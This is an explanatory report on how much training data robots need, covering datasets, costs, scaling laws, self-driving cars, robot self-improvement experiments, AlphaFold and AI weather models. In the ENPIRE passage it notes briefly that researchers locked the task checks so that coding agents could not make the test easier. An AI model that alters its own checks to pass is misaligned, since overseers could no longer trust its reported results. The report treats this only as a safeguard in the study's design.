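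Egocentric data, from cameras and sensors that people wear while they work, varies much more in quality. *EgoDex* (2025) contains 829 hours in which Apple's Vision Pro headset tracked every finger joint. The motion-capture company Noitom recorded 132 actors in more detail. Its 617.5 hours of data are accurate to less than a millimetre, and part of the data also tracks the objects the actors handled. According to 凤凰网科技's *诺亦腾机器人开源HiPHI数据集* (2026), a Chinese news report, Noitom can produce over 100,000 hours of high-quality data a year for its partners. That is a lot for motion capture but only a fifth of what Generalist's wearables collect.

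Plain video is the cheapest kind of data. YouTube alone has about 35,000 years of it, a third of Goldberg's gap, though much of it doesn't show anyone handling objects. To make video useful for training robots, software has to find the hands in each frame, estimate their 3D positions, separate their movement from the camera's, and then work out which robot movements would have the same effect. Label Studio, which makes annotation software and so has an interest in saying so, calls this one of the largest annotation problems in robotics. Goldberg did not expect a solution in the foreseeable future, because small errors in finger position make the data unreliable.

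| Source | What it records well | What is missing or unreliable | What limits the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The robot's own movements | Touch, natural speed | Robots and operators |
| Wearable pincers | Movement of a simple gripper at natural speed | The robot's joints and motors | Devices and people to wear them |
| Egocentric video with hand tracking | Natural use of both hands | Force, touch | Headsets and access to workplaces |
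| Plain video | A huge variety of activities | Exact movement, force, touch | Processing |
| Simulation | Every position and force in the simulated scene | Realistic contact and friction | Building accurate scenes |

An hour of varied data can be more useful than an hour of data from the type of robot being used. Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, trained versions of its model π0.5 that each left out one data source. The test robots could move around a home, and about 400 hours of the training data came from the same type of robot. The full model followed instructions correctly 86% of the time. That fell to 66% without recordings from a different type of robot, which was stationary and had been used in many other homes. Removing text and pictures from the web made no difference, but this test covered only familiar kinds of objects, and web data might matter more for unfamiliar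 ones.

The largest totals also need careful reading because hours don't measure variety. Build AI's 100,000-hour release features 14,228 factory workers, an average of about seven hours each. An assembly-line worker may repeat the same few movements throughout those seven hours.

### What it costs to process

The storage needed per hour of data depends on what is recorded. Build AI's *Egocentric-100K* has 100,405 hours of single-camera, low-resolution video and takes up 24.79 terabytes, or about a quarter of a gigabyte per hour. *Xperience-10M* has 10,000 hours with six video streams, depth measurements and whole-body motion capture. It takes up about a petabyte, or 100 gigabytes per hour, about 400 times as much.

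If storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, keeping 876 million hours of recordings would cost about $4 million a month in the simpler format and $1.75 billion a month in the richer one. In the richer format, the total storage bill would exceed the cost of paying people $10 an hour to make the recordings within half a year. A company could delete most of the raw recordings after extracting the movements, but then it couldn't reprocess them later with better software.

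Processing the recordings can also cost about as much as wages. Generalist uses on the order of 10,000 processor cores for this and has laid its own internet lines to upload the recordings. If the cores run constantly and process 10,000 new hours of recordings a week, each recorded hour takes about 170 core-hours. At an assumed 4 cents per core-hour, processing costs roughly $7 per recorded hour. The cost would be lower if the cores also reprocess older data. Training is fast by comparison, since the system can go through 6.85 years of recordings per day, or all 270,000 hours in four and a half days.

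### Why simulation works for backflips but not for a glass of water

A simulator can run thousands of robots at once and record every movement exactly. Robots have learned to fly, walk and do backflips this way. But Goldberg calls simulation "notoriously unreliable" for handling objects, because the result depends on tiny deformations and on friction between surfaces that nobody can measure accurately.

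For example, a gripper with two fingers holds a 300-gram glass, which weighs 2.94 newtons. Each finger presses with 3.1 newtons. If the coefficient of friction is 0.5, the fingers can support 2 × 0.5 × 3.1 = 3.1 newtons, and the glass stays up. If the glass is damp and the coefficient is actually 0.45, they can support only 2.8 newtons, and the glass falls. A 10% error in the estimate of a drone's weight would make it fly slightly too low, but here a 10% error in friction is enough to make the gripper drop the glass. The robot could press harder to be safe, but this would crush something soft like a strawberry.

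Simulators have improved since Goldberg wrote. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes an NVIDIA release that models cables, cloth and hands with many joints. The company MicroAGI uses it to train a robot arm to swap Ethernet cables, a job that depends on contact. But NVIDIA sells the chips and tools for such work, and it gives no success rate for the cable swaps.

Another approach is to learn the simulator from video, so that engineers don't have to build each scene by hand. NVIDIA trained DreamDojo, a model that predicts how a scene will change when a robot acts, on 44,000 hours of first-person video, according to VentureBeat. Such a model has to infer friction, which is invisible, from how objects move. It can learn only about the materials and grips in its videos, so it still needs varied recordings.

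### How much does more data help?

Generalist tested whether robots improve predictably with data, as language models do. It trained copies of GEN-0 on different amounts of general data, then trained each copy further on 16 sets of tasks, such as building with Lego and packing fast food. More general data reduced the error in predicting the next movement on all 16. Generalist found that the error follows

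L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where D is the number of recorded movement sequences in the general data, and D_c and α are constants that the company fits for each set of tasks. Halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times as much data. If α is 0.5, that is four times as much, if it is 0.3, ten times, and if it is 0.1, about a thousand times. A scaling law can therefore be very good or very bad news for the data gap, depending on α.

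The error can't keep falling towards zero as data grows, as this formula implies, because people pick up the same shirt in different ways and no model can predict which way somebody will choose. Network size also matters, since a model with one billion adjustable numbers soon stopped benefiting from more data, while models with six or seven billion kept improving.

A robot with a lower prediction error can still fail at its job, because small mistakes add up. If a job takes 100 movements and each succeeds 99% of the time, the job succeeds only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per movement, it succeeds 90% of the time. So Generalist also compared its models on real robots, without telling the evaluators which model they were watching. Success rates rose with the amount of general data, but the best results, up to 99% in some cases, also needed more than 550 hours of recordings of the tasks themselves.

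The company concluded that quality and diversity matter more than volume. It based this on a comparison of eight datasets from different suppliers, some recording specific tasks and others recording people doing whatever they liked. On tests of dexterity, the prediction error was only about 5% higher with the worst dataset than with the best. The published comparison doesn't give the size of the datasets, so readers can't tell how improving quality compares with, for example, doubling the hours of data. The results from Physical Intelligence are better evidence for the value of variety.

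Training on more human video also improved robot performance in NVIDIA's EgoScale project. Researchers estimated the position of 21 points on each hand in 20,854 hours of video and converted them into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 independent movements. They added about 50 hours from people whose gloves and cameras matched the robot's setup, and about 4 hours from the robot itself. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that average task completion rose from 30% with 1,000 hours of video to 71% with 20,000. The video also helped a robot hand with only three fingers.

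Models given more data often get more training as well, which could explain such results. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) rules this out by fixing the number of training steps and repeating the smaller datasets. Performance still rose with each addition of data, up to 7,831 hours. Not every method works this well, though. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), which studies up to 50,000 hours, notes that other teams found limited or inconsistent gains.

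The largest test so far increased the amount of human video from 1,000 hours to a million. According to *ZEGO* (2026), this raised the average score of Dyna-2, another robot model, on 14 tasks from 20% to 53%, while the robot data stayed the same. That is 11 percentage points for every tenfold increase in video. If the trend continued, 876 million hours would bring the score to about 85%, and 95% would take 6.6 billion hours. Even if collection doubled every year from one million hours, reaching 6.6 billion would take almost 13 years.

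The EgoScale results suggest that 95% completion would take only about 120,000 hours of data, which NVIDIA already has, because completion rose by about 32 points with each tenfold increase in data. This extrapolation and the previous one differ by a factor of more than 50,000. The projects used different tasks, robots and methods, and neither trend is likely to stay straight up to 95%. Still, how much data robots need is much more uncertain than how much companies are collecting.

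NVIDIA's newer model, GR00T 2, is evidence for the smaller number. Its training data includes the 100,000 published hours of Human-1M. Docca reports an average success rate of 71% across 50 tasks after one demonstration of each, and 95% after five. Without any demonstrations, the model completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once. That is a weak test, since a robot that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

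### What GEN-1's 99% means

GEN-1's success rates are the strongest published evidence that training on recordings of people can make robots reliable. Generalist reports an average success rate of 99% for the model, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a version without general training. GEN-1's general training included no robot data, and each task then required about one hour of robot data.

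| Task | No general training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The averages of 19% and 64% exactly match the averages for these three tasks, so the headline comparison seems to be based on them alone. The company chose the tasks and measured the results itself, and it says that not every task it tried reached such rates.

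Generalist also filmed long runs without human help, including 200 folded boxes and more than 1,800 packed blocks. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time has a 13% chance of folding 200 boxes in a row and practically no chance of packing 1,800 blocks in a row. Generalist's robot must therefore succeed more than 99% of the time at packing blocks, unless it sometimes failed and recovered by itself. For the boxes, the company may just have published a good run.

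Even a 99% success rate may be too low for unsupervised work. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, so if it failed 1% of the time, it would spoil about three boxes an hour. Generalist acknowledges that some jobs need higher success rates.

It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from data. The training data roughly doubled from GEN-0 to GEN-1, while the failure rate fell from 36% to 1%. Doubling the data would halve the prediction error only if the exponent α in Generalist's own scaling law were 1. The company also credits better training methods, including having the robot learn from its own attempts. In some tests, GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task-specific data.

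This partly supports Davidson's view that better algorithms will reduce the data needed for each new job. Google DeepMind (2026) similarly reports a model that adapts to a new robot body with a few hours of data. But the algorithms achieved this only after people had recorded hundreds of thousands of hours of manual work, as we would expect from Reed's argument. Also, all of GEN-1's published tasks involve handling objects at a fixed station, so they provide little evidence about how much data a robot would need to repair a roof or lift a patient.

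### Can engineering replace the data?

Goldberg's answer to the gap is "good old-fashioned engineering". A network that controls a robot from camera to motor has to learn everything from examples, including geometry that engineers already understand. In a modular system, the network might only have to choose where to grip a parcel. Formulas then calculate the joint angles that bring the gripper there, and a planning program finds a path that doesn't hit anything. Engineers can test and repair each part separately.

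Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, which sorts parcels this way. Its machines have handled more than 100 million parcels and recorded 22 years of data. That is far more than the one year in his estimate of the gap, but it covers only parcels. The machines still drop a parcel a few times an hour and need a person to help, so their reliability seems comparable to GEN-1's.

Many technology leaders think such engineering will be unnecessary. According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, believe the approach behind chatbots will give humanoid robots a wide range of skills within a few years. Goldberg disagrees with them mainly about timing, since he also expects learned systems to win eventually.

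The main weakness of his approach is that engineers have to design a new system for each kind of job, and there aren't enough engineers to do this. AI may be able to make up for the shortage of engineers much sooner than the shortage of data, because the work is mostly writing and testing code. At MicroAGI, AI agents already build and calibrate the simulations for the cable-swapping robot. Docca also describes agents that write readable control programs for robots, and GR00T 2 has an interface that lets such agents combine its skills and recover from errors. Better AI programmers could therefore put robots into warehouses and factories before anyone closes the data gap. They would help less with laundry or nursing, where objects bend, people move, and engineers have no good formulas to start from.

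## How quickly do machines learn from working in the real world?

A robot can record training data while doing paid work. Engineers use the recordings to improve the next version, and customers give the better version more work, which produces more recordings. This is the deployment loop, which Goldberg calls a "data flywheel". Unlike footage of people at work, these recordings show the robot's own mistakes, and customers pay for most of the collection.

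Getting started is difficult because nobody wants to use a robot that isn't good enough yet, and a robot that isn't in use collects no data. Factories already have thousands of robots working around the clock, but most repeat the same few movements, and Goldberg notes that their owners save little of the data. Companies therefore start with a task in which the objects vary but the setting hardly does, and keep people on hand for situations the robot can't handle.

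Learning can also slow as the machine improves. A robot that attempts 1,000 tasks a day and fails at 1% of them gives its engineers ten failures a day to learn from. Once it fails at only 0.01%, they get one failure every ten days, and they would need 100 robots to keep finding ten a day. The last gains in reliability therefore require a large fleet, and factories, customers and regulators limit how fast a company can build one.

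### From a desert race to half a million rides a week

Self-driving cars have gone through this process for longer than any other robot.

| Year | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 1995 | A Carnegie Mellon University car steers itself for 98% of a trip across the United States, while researchers work the pedals |
| 2004 | No vehicle finishes a 142-mile desert race organised by the US military's research agency, and the best one covers about 7 miles |
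| 2005 | Five vehicles finish a similar race |
| 2009 | Google starts the project that later becomes the company Waymo |
| 2020 | Waymo opens rides without a human driver to the public in the Phoenix area |
| 2025 | Waymo opens freeway rides to the public |
| 2026 | Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week |

Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles up to June 2026, according to the company's own analysis (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, 2026). But on November 11, California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had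 also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

The safety analysis and the ban are compatible, because an average over hundreds of millions of miles is little help in predicting how a car will behave in a situation it encounters once in a million miles.

### What took so long?

Missing data, the need to prove safety, expensive hardware and regulation all delayed self-driving cars. These causes overlap too much for anyone to say how many years each one added, but an AI that learned better would have helped with some more than others.

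The lack of data mattered most for rare events like the freeway closure. By early 2020, Waymo's cars had driven about 20 million miles on public roads, mostly with a safety driver, and billions more in simulation. They still meet situations they can't handle, and Goldberg notes that remote operators guide them in those cases.

Proving that a driverless car is safe can take more driving than teaching it to drive. There are about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. To be 95% confident that its cars have a lower rate, a company would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death. If each car drives 50,000 miles a year, a fleet of 100 would take 50 years to drive that far, and a fleet of 3,000 would take 20 months. A major software update also weakens the evidence, because older software drove the earlier miles. However, Waymo opened its service long before it had driven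 that far and could gather the evidence while carrying passengers, so the need for proof delayed its expansion more than its launch.

Hardware was a problem mainly in the early years, when a single rooftop laser scanner cost about $75,000. Waymo said in 2017 that it had cut that cost by more than 90%. Regulation is harder to separate from the other causes, since regulators often act after a technical failure. In October 2023, California suspended the permits of Cruise, a Waymo competitor, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another driver had knocked into its path. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. One accident can therefore stop a company from running its cars and collecting data that might have prevented later accidents.

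### Would a better learner have needed fewer miles?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite self-driving cars as evidence that AI will learn slowly in the physical world. According to Transformer's summary of their case study, the cars improved through practice much as AlphaZero did, but took decades instead of hours because safety and practical considerations limit how quickly each version can learn.

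Optimists such as Davidson can reply that the cars just learned inefficiently. Transformer notes that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, which is 600 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's cars had driven about 33,000 times that distance by early 2020.

This comparison overstates how quickly teenagers learn to drive. A new driver has already spent 16 years learning to see, judge distances and guess what other people will do. Teenagers are also bad drivers, with about three times as many fatal crashes per mile as adults. The public accepts them after a short test partly because it has a century of experience with how new drivers turn out, which it didn't have with driverless cars.

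A much better learner would probably not have needed most of the training miles, and might have recognised a closed freeway without having seen many of them. It would not have made laser scanners cheaper, and it would have needed just as many miles to show a low death rate statistically. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger about the time it takes to earn trust than about the time it takes to learn. The case also doesn't show how fast a future AI would learn, because nobody had such an AI to put in a car.

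### Why parcel sorters could start sooner

Ambi Robotics had a much easier start with its parcel sorters, which collected their 22 years of data within four years. If the data covers all of the 100 million parcels they handled, the average machine sorted about 520 an hour. At a few drops an hour, it drops less than 1% of parcels.

The movements needed to sort parcels are at least as complex as those needed to drive. Goldberg said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that an object in space can move in three directions and rotate around three axes, while a hand with fingers has about 20 independent movements. The number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of independent movements. Driving a car mostly involves controlling its steering and speed.

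Parcels are easier than driving because mistakes do less harm. When a machine drops a parcel, a worker picks it up, but a car that made a serious mistake several times an hour could never carry passengers. Ambi's machines could therefore start working, and learning, at a level of reliability that would be unacceptable in a car. The company has since moved on to stacking parcels, which Goldberg describes as very different from sorting. He says the sorting data made this possible but gives no figures for how much it helped.

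If other jobs follow this pattern, robots will learn fastest where mistakes do little harm, such as in warehouses, and slowest in surgery or the care of frail people. An AI company could not get around this just by spending more, because it could not let a clumsy robot practise on patients.

### Why robots can't practise like software

In these examples, many engineers study the failures and decide what to change. The deployment loop would be much faster if robots could improve without them. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai et al., 2026) reviews attempts to do this.

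An AI that rewrites its own code can test a new version within seconds and restore the old one if the test fails. After a robot attempts a physical task, a person or another system has to judge whether the attempt worked and put the objects back. Each attempt also wears the hardware slightly, and any object the robot crushes has to be replaced.

Judging automatically whether a robot's attempt succeeded is difficult. Luo and colleagues cite a test in which 13 AI models judged 2,197 attempts at handling objects. The best model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 77%. Suppose a robot succeeds at 20% of its attempts, and a model judges both successes and failures correctly 77% of the time. The model would correctly label 15.4% of all attempts as successes and wrongly label another 18.4% as successes. More than half of the "successes" in the next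 round of training data would therefore be failures, and the robot would learn to repeat them.

*So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues, 2024) describes how such problems forced the researchers to choose ever simpler tasks. They gave up on folding general laundry and tried folding a single sock, but a program trained to recognise a folded sock was still wrong 10–20% of the time. They switched to hanging an oven mitt on a hook, where success was easy to detect by colour. The robot's success rate then fell over several hundred attempts, although its software hadn't changed. It recovered after the mitt was left unused for several hours, so the handling had probably deformed the mitt. About once in 100 attempts the mitt also got stuck or fell out of reach, until the researchers tied a string to it. They eventually switched to tasks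 using a roll of tape and a plastic nut.

These problems get worse when nobody is watching the robot. *Physical AI* (2026), another review, warns that a robot can keep recording after a sensor has frozen or a reset has failed, and so collect useless or mislabelled data.

### When practice stops helping

Mirchandani and colleagues then tested whether practice helps when these problems are under control. They used the tape and nut tasks and five simulated ones. A robot learned from human demonstrations, practised alone, and then trained again on the demonstrations and its own successful attempts. The study included more than 100 hours of unsupervised practice.

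Success rates typically rose by about 10%, then levelled off. Further rounds of practice sometimes helped but could also make the robot worse. A few more human demonstrations consistently helped more than even ten times as much data from the robot's own practice.

This is probably because a robot's successes mostly show what it can already do. On two tasks, human demonstrations helped more when they started from positions where the robot had failed than from random ones. Letting the robot practise from the positions where it had failed brought no extra benefit, because it could not work out what to do differently.

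The study trained its robots from scratch on one task at a time. A robot with broad earlier training might try more useful alternatives when it fails.

### Two rounds of laundry

An experiment by Physical Intelligence suggests that broad training makes practice more productive. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) starts with a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. In its method, RECAP, the robot attempts a task and people record whether it succeeded. A second network learns to predict, from any point in an attempt, how much longer the robot needs to finish. If an action leaves the robot closer to finishing than expected, the system labels it as good. The robot then trains on all its attempts, including the failures, with these labels attached. When the robot is working, the system tells it to produce good actions.

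In the laundry test, four robots folded T-shirts and shorts without human corrections, making 300 attempts in each of two rounds. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and the number of items folded per hour rose by 50% over the two rounds. Assembling cardboard boxes took more practice, with 600 unsupervised attempts and 360 with human corrections in each round. Output fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second.

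This is fast compared with self-driving cars. In the evaluations, the robots had at most 200 seconds to fold each item. If the same limit applied during practice, 300 attempts took no more than 17 robot-hours, or about four hours for four robots. Box assembly had a ten-minute limit, so a round could take up to 160 robot-hours. Neither figure includes resets. People still did those by hand and judged the attempts.

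Better learning methods can shorten practice further. Luo and colleagues report that a robot using a new method learned to plug in a USB connector with 99% success after half an hour of real-world practice, while an older method needed about five hours to reach 100%. This evidence comes only from a short task in which failure has minor consequences.

### When AI agents run the experiments

In RECAP, people designed the training method and the robots only supplied experience. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave more of the research to AI. Coding agents first worked with people to build safety limits, an automatic reset and an automatic check for each task. The researchers then locked these parts so that the agents couldn't make the test easier. After that, the agents read the literature, changed the training code, tried it on real robots and studied the results without human help.

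The agents reached a 99% success rate within eight tries on tasks such as putting pins into narrow holes and cutting a zip tie. If the tries were independent, a robot with only a 44% chance of success on each try would reach that rate. The pin task had a stricter requirement of 50 successes in a row.

Three agents learned to push a T-shaped block into position in simulation, but two of them failed with a real block, whose friction and movement varied from one attempt to the next.

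Adding robots sped up the work, but much less than proportionally. The block task took about five hours with one robot and about two with eight, so the larger fleet used about 16 robot-hours instead of five. Each agent spent more of its time reading about the other agents' work, which left the robots idle more often, and the cost of running the agents grew faster than the fleet.

Slow thinking was therefore partly what limited this experiment. Luo and colleagues cite an even clearer case, in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a humanoid robot. The model spent about 90% of each run deliberating, and one attempt to handle an object took over an hour. Faster AI would directly speed up this kind of physical learning, until the robots were busy all the time.

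### What lets one improvement lead to the next

A robot can improve at a task without getting better at learning. Luo and colleagues identify four conditions for a gain to carry over into later rounds and illustrate them with a robot that keeps missing a grasp.

| Condition | How the grasping robot could fail it | Evidence from an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The feedback shows what the robot still lacks | It practises grasps that it already makes well | Two sets of 200 successful attempts taught robots to succeed in 30 and in 16 of 30 trials. Only the better set included recoveries from positions the learner had got itself into |
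| The rest of the system can use the change | It predicts contact better, but its controller can't use the prediction | A better planner helped less when the software that turned its plans into movements stayed the same |
| The gain survives changes in behaviour, task or hardware | Its fix stops working with a new gripper | Long training inside a learned simulator raised the predicted score while success on the real robot fell |
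| Practice remains safe and affordable | It practises until the gripper wears out | A robot that also learned to reset its own task needed a person only occasionally |

The conditions overlap, and Luo and colleagues present them as a way to diagnose problems, not as a tested theory. But they help explain why adding robots or hours of data may achieve little. If a robot fails the first condition, for example, a larger fleet only produces more recordings of what the robots have already learned.

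### Has any robot improved the way it improves?

According to Luo and colleagues, a series of better robots counts as recursive self-improvement only if whatever revises the learning method, such as ENPIRE's coding agents, also gets better at making revisions by learning from earlier ones. They propose testing this in two steps.

In the first step, the agent gets a new set of failures and revises the learning method twice, once with its notes from earlier repairs and once without them. Two identical robots then train with the two methods, with everything else kept the same. If the notes helped, the robot using the method revised with them should learn better. In the second step, the agent uses its notes to revise itself. The new agent has to produce better learning methods than both the old agent and a version that revised itself without the notes.

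No physical study in the review has isolated either effect. ENPIRE came fairly close to isolating the first. Its agents wrote down what they had learned from inserting pins, and agents given those notes had a high success rate at inserting graphics chips into a circuit board. But the researchers didn't run the same experiment without the notes, so the agents might have done just as well without them.

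Such comparisons already exist in software. In one, AI agents designed rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot. The median score was 0.372 when the agent that made the improvements could also modify itself, compared with 0.213 when it stayed fixed. This suggests that recursion can help design how a robot learns, at least when a simulator can check the results quickly and cheaply.

The lack of a physical result is weak evidence that recursion doesn't work on robots, because no one has run the right experiment. It wouldn't take much robot time. Luo and colleagues estimate that a basic version needs about 1,200 training attempts, not counting evaluation, resets or repetitions. At two minutes each, those attempts would take 40 robot-hours.

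An agent would need more time to become good at revising learning methods from experience, because it has to test each revision with at least one round of physical practice. If a round takes four hours on four robots, as in the laundry experiment, testing 100 revisions once each takes about 17 days of continuous work. Ten groups of four robots could finish in less than two days if the agents can learn from revisions tested at the same time.

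## Which AI successes in science depended on data that took decades to collect?

Robotics companies have to produce nearly all of their own training data, but developers working on some scientific problems could use data from researchers who had spent decades measuring the same kind of thing and storing the results in a standard form. The best-known example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

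### How biologists built AlphaFold's training data

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Machines can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but finding the shape is slow. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers put the protein's gene into cells that make the protein, then purify it and try to grow a crystal from it. They then fire X-rays at the crystal and calculate the positions of the atoms from how the rays scatter. Determining a single structure takes months to years, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021).

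Biologists deposit the finished structures in the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive. It opened in 1971 with seven structures and held nearly 200,000 by 2022, according to the review *Protein Data Bank*. At least 60,000 structural biologists have contributed, according to *RCSB Protein Data Bank (RCSB.org)*. *Structural biology* reports that the archive held more than 170,000 structures when DeepMind trained the second version of AlphaFold. The training set included only those released by the end of April 2018, which covered 47 years of results.

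*PDBe and PDBe‐KB* cites an estimate that reproducing the whole Protein Data Bank archive would cost around $19 billion, or about $95,000 per structure. Training AlphaFold took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips.

Collecting such a dataset need not take 47 years. The archive held nearly 90,000 structures around 2013, so more than half of the 2022 total was added in under a decade. Biologists also chose proteins to answer their own questions, not to train a network. A funder who wanted the dataset from the start could probably have had it sooner, though measurement methods had to improve first.

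### What the algorithm added

Every research group could download the same archive, so the data can't explain why AlphaFold outperformed its competitors. Every two years, groups compete in a contest called CASP to predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020 AlphaFold's median error was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best group's was 2.8 ångströms.

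DeepMind had also done best in the 2018 contest, with a different design. *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Antibodies* reports that this first AlphaFold was trained on 29,427 structures and made accurate predictions for 24 of the 43 hardest targets. The second version was not trained on any structures released after that contest began, though it could look up newer structures of related proteins when it made a prediction. Its improvement therefore probably came mostly from a better network, more protein sequences and fuller use of existing measurements.

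The new network has some geometry built in. If one amino acid is close to a second, and the second is close to a third, then the first and third can't be far apart. The network uses these triangles of amino acids to update its estimates for each pair, and repeatedly feeds its predicted structure back in to refine it. Jumper and colleagues say this kind of design lets it learn far more efficiently from the limited data in the archive.

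AlphaFold also relied on a much larger collection of protein sequences. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes along with a compensating mutation in the other. The network can therefore use aligned sequences of related proteins from many species to infer which parts are probably in contact. One of its sequence databases covers 2.2 billion sequences. When the researchers removed two large sequence collections, the average accuracy score fell by 6.1 points out of 100. Scores for most proteins hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points.

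Synthetic data also improved accuracy considerably. An early version of the network predicted structures for about 350,000 sequences, and the researchers kept the confident predictions. They then trained a new network, drawing 75% of the examples from these predictions and 25% from the archive. However, the early version could make useful predictions only because it had learned from measured structures.

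A computer could in principle work out a protein's shape from physics alone. Researchers tried this for decades, but the calculations are too large even for moderate-sized proteins. The archive's data partly made up for the computing power they lacked.

After decades of experiments, measured structures covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*). AlphaFold's public database now has over 214 million predicted structures (*AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024*), more than 1,000 for every measured one.

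### Where AlphaFold is weak

AlphaFold's accuracy falls substantially when a protein has fewer than about 30 known relatives, while having more than 100 adds little. This is good evidence that missing data limits its accuracy, because the network and the effort behind it are the same however many relatives a protein has.

AlphaFold was also much weaker on proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with other kinds of protein chain. Missing measurements are a less convincing explanation for this weakness, since Jumper and colleagues expected a later system built on the same ideas to fix it. Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape, so there is no single structure to predict, and AlphaFold usually marks them as uncertain.

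### Weather models need new observations every day

AI weather models learn mostly from a record called ERA5. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made it by combining past observations with a physics-based model that fills the gaps. It gives hourly estimates for the whole atmosphere since 1940, but developers generally use only those since 1979, when satellites began to monitor the globe (*Signature Kernel Scoring Rule* (2025)). *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) compares ten AI weather models, all trained mainly on ERA5.

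These models beat the leading physics-based ones on many standard scores. *AIFS* (2024), which describes ECMWF's own AI model, reports that they also produce a forecast within minutes on a single graphics chip, while a physics-based model needs on the order of 1,000 processors.

That model didn't need all the decades available. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) compares a version first trained on data from 1979–2022 with one first trained on data from 1993–2022. Their forecasts were equally good in the northern hemisphere and only slightly different in the southern. Both versions had also been trained further on recent years, which probably hid some of the difference.

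But a weather model needs observations for more than training. Every forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, and nearly all AI models still get that estimate from a physics-based system. The starting error matters because weather is chaotic. Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *HealDA*, write the error after time t as roughly

error(t) ≈ error(0) × e^((λ + δλ)t)

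where λ is the atmosphere's own rate of error growth and δλ is what an imperfect model adds. Errors roughly double each day, so a starting estimate that is twice as bad costs about one day of useful forecast.

HealDA is an AI system that turns about 10 million observations into a starting estimate for a weather forecast in under a second. High in the atmosphere, its estimate differs from the ERA5 reanalysis by 50–100% more than ECMWF's operational estimate does, and forecasts that start from it lose a little less than a day of lead time.

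According to an ECMWF presentation, better models could extend weather forecasts by one or two days, and better starting conditions could extend them by four or five. If errors double every day, gaining four days would require starting errors 16 times smaller. Better processing of existing observations could provide part of that reduction, but probably not all of it.

ECMWF's *A comparison of observing system experiments with the physics based IFS* (2026) withheld one group of observations at a time from a physics-based weather forecasting system and an AI system, and both made worse forecasts. In the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, forecasts worsened most when the observations from weather stations, balloons and aircraft were removed together.

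Smaller gaps in the data do less harm. *ObsCast*, an AI system that forecasts without a physics-based model, lost almost no accuracy when researchers randomly removed 30% of its surface stations, and only a little when they removed 50% (*Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026)). But it still had all its other observations, and random gaps are easier to fill than gaps that cover a whole region or type of instrument.

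The United States is cutting some of its weather observations. The government has reduced its next series of weather satellites from six to four and their instruments from five to two, as Rosenberg (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Cuts to Satellite Program Could Undermine Weather Forecasting*. This lowers the expected cost from $19.6 billion to $13 billion. Government auditors say it is unclear whether the new satellites will match the current ones.

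In April 2026, tornadoes struck near Kansas City after an afternoon forecast that gave no chance of them. *Why the US may be unprepared for a deadly storm season* (Dineen, 2026) reports that several balloon launches in the region had been late or missing that morning, which may have contributed to the forecast error. The weather service says its models show no sign of getting worse, and one failed forecast isn't enough to tell whether they are.

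### Building a dataset for cells

Biologists have no comparable record of how cells respond to drugs or genetic changes. Alex Rives, head of science at the research organisation Biohub, says existing datasets cover hundreds of millions of cells, but that a model able to predict cell behaviour accurately may need billions or even trillions. The Chinese news report *AI企业向生物学研究链条上游延伸* (朱, 2026) adds that most existing data describes the state of cells and too little shows how they change after an intervention.

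The numbers get so large because a cell's response to a drug depends on many things. Testing 10,000 drugs on 1,000 types of cell, at five doses and four points in time, with 100 cells for each combination, would mean measuring 20 billion cells. Testing every pair of those drugs, at only one dose and one point in time, would take 5 trillion.

In October 2026, Biohub and its partners announced $1.8 billion for open data of this kind. Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) gives the contributions:

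| Contributor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Biohub | $500 million | $400 million for new measuring technology, $100 million for outside research |
| US Department of Energy | over $500 million in five years | Measurement, modelling and computing |
| US National Institutes of Health | over $500 million | Datasets that earlier federal spending paid for |
| Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta | $300 million | New technology and datasets |

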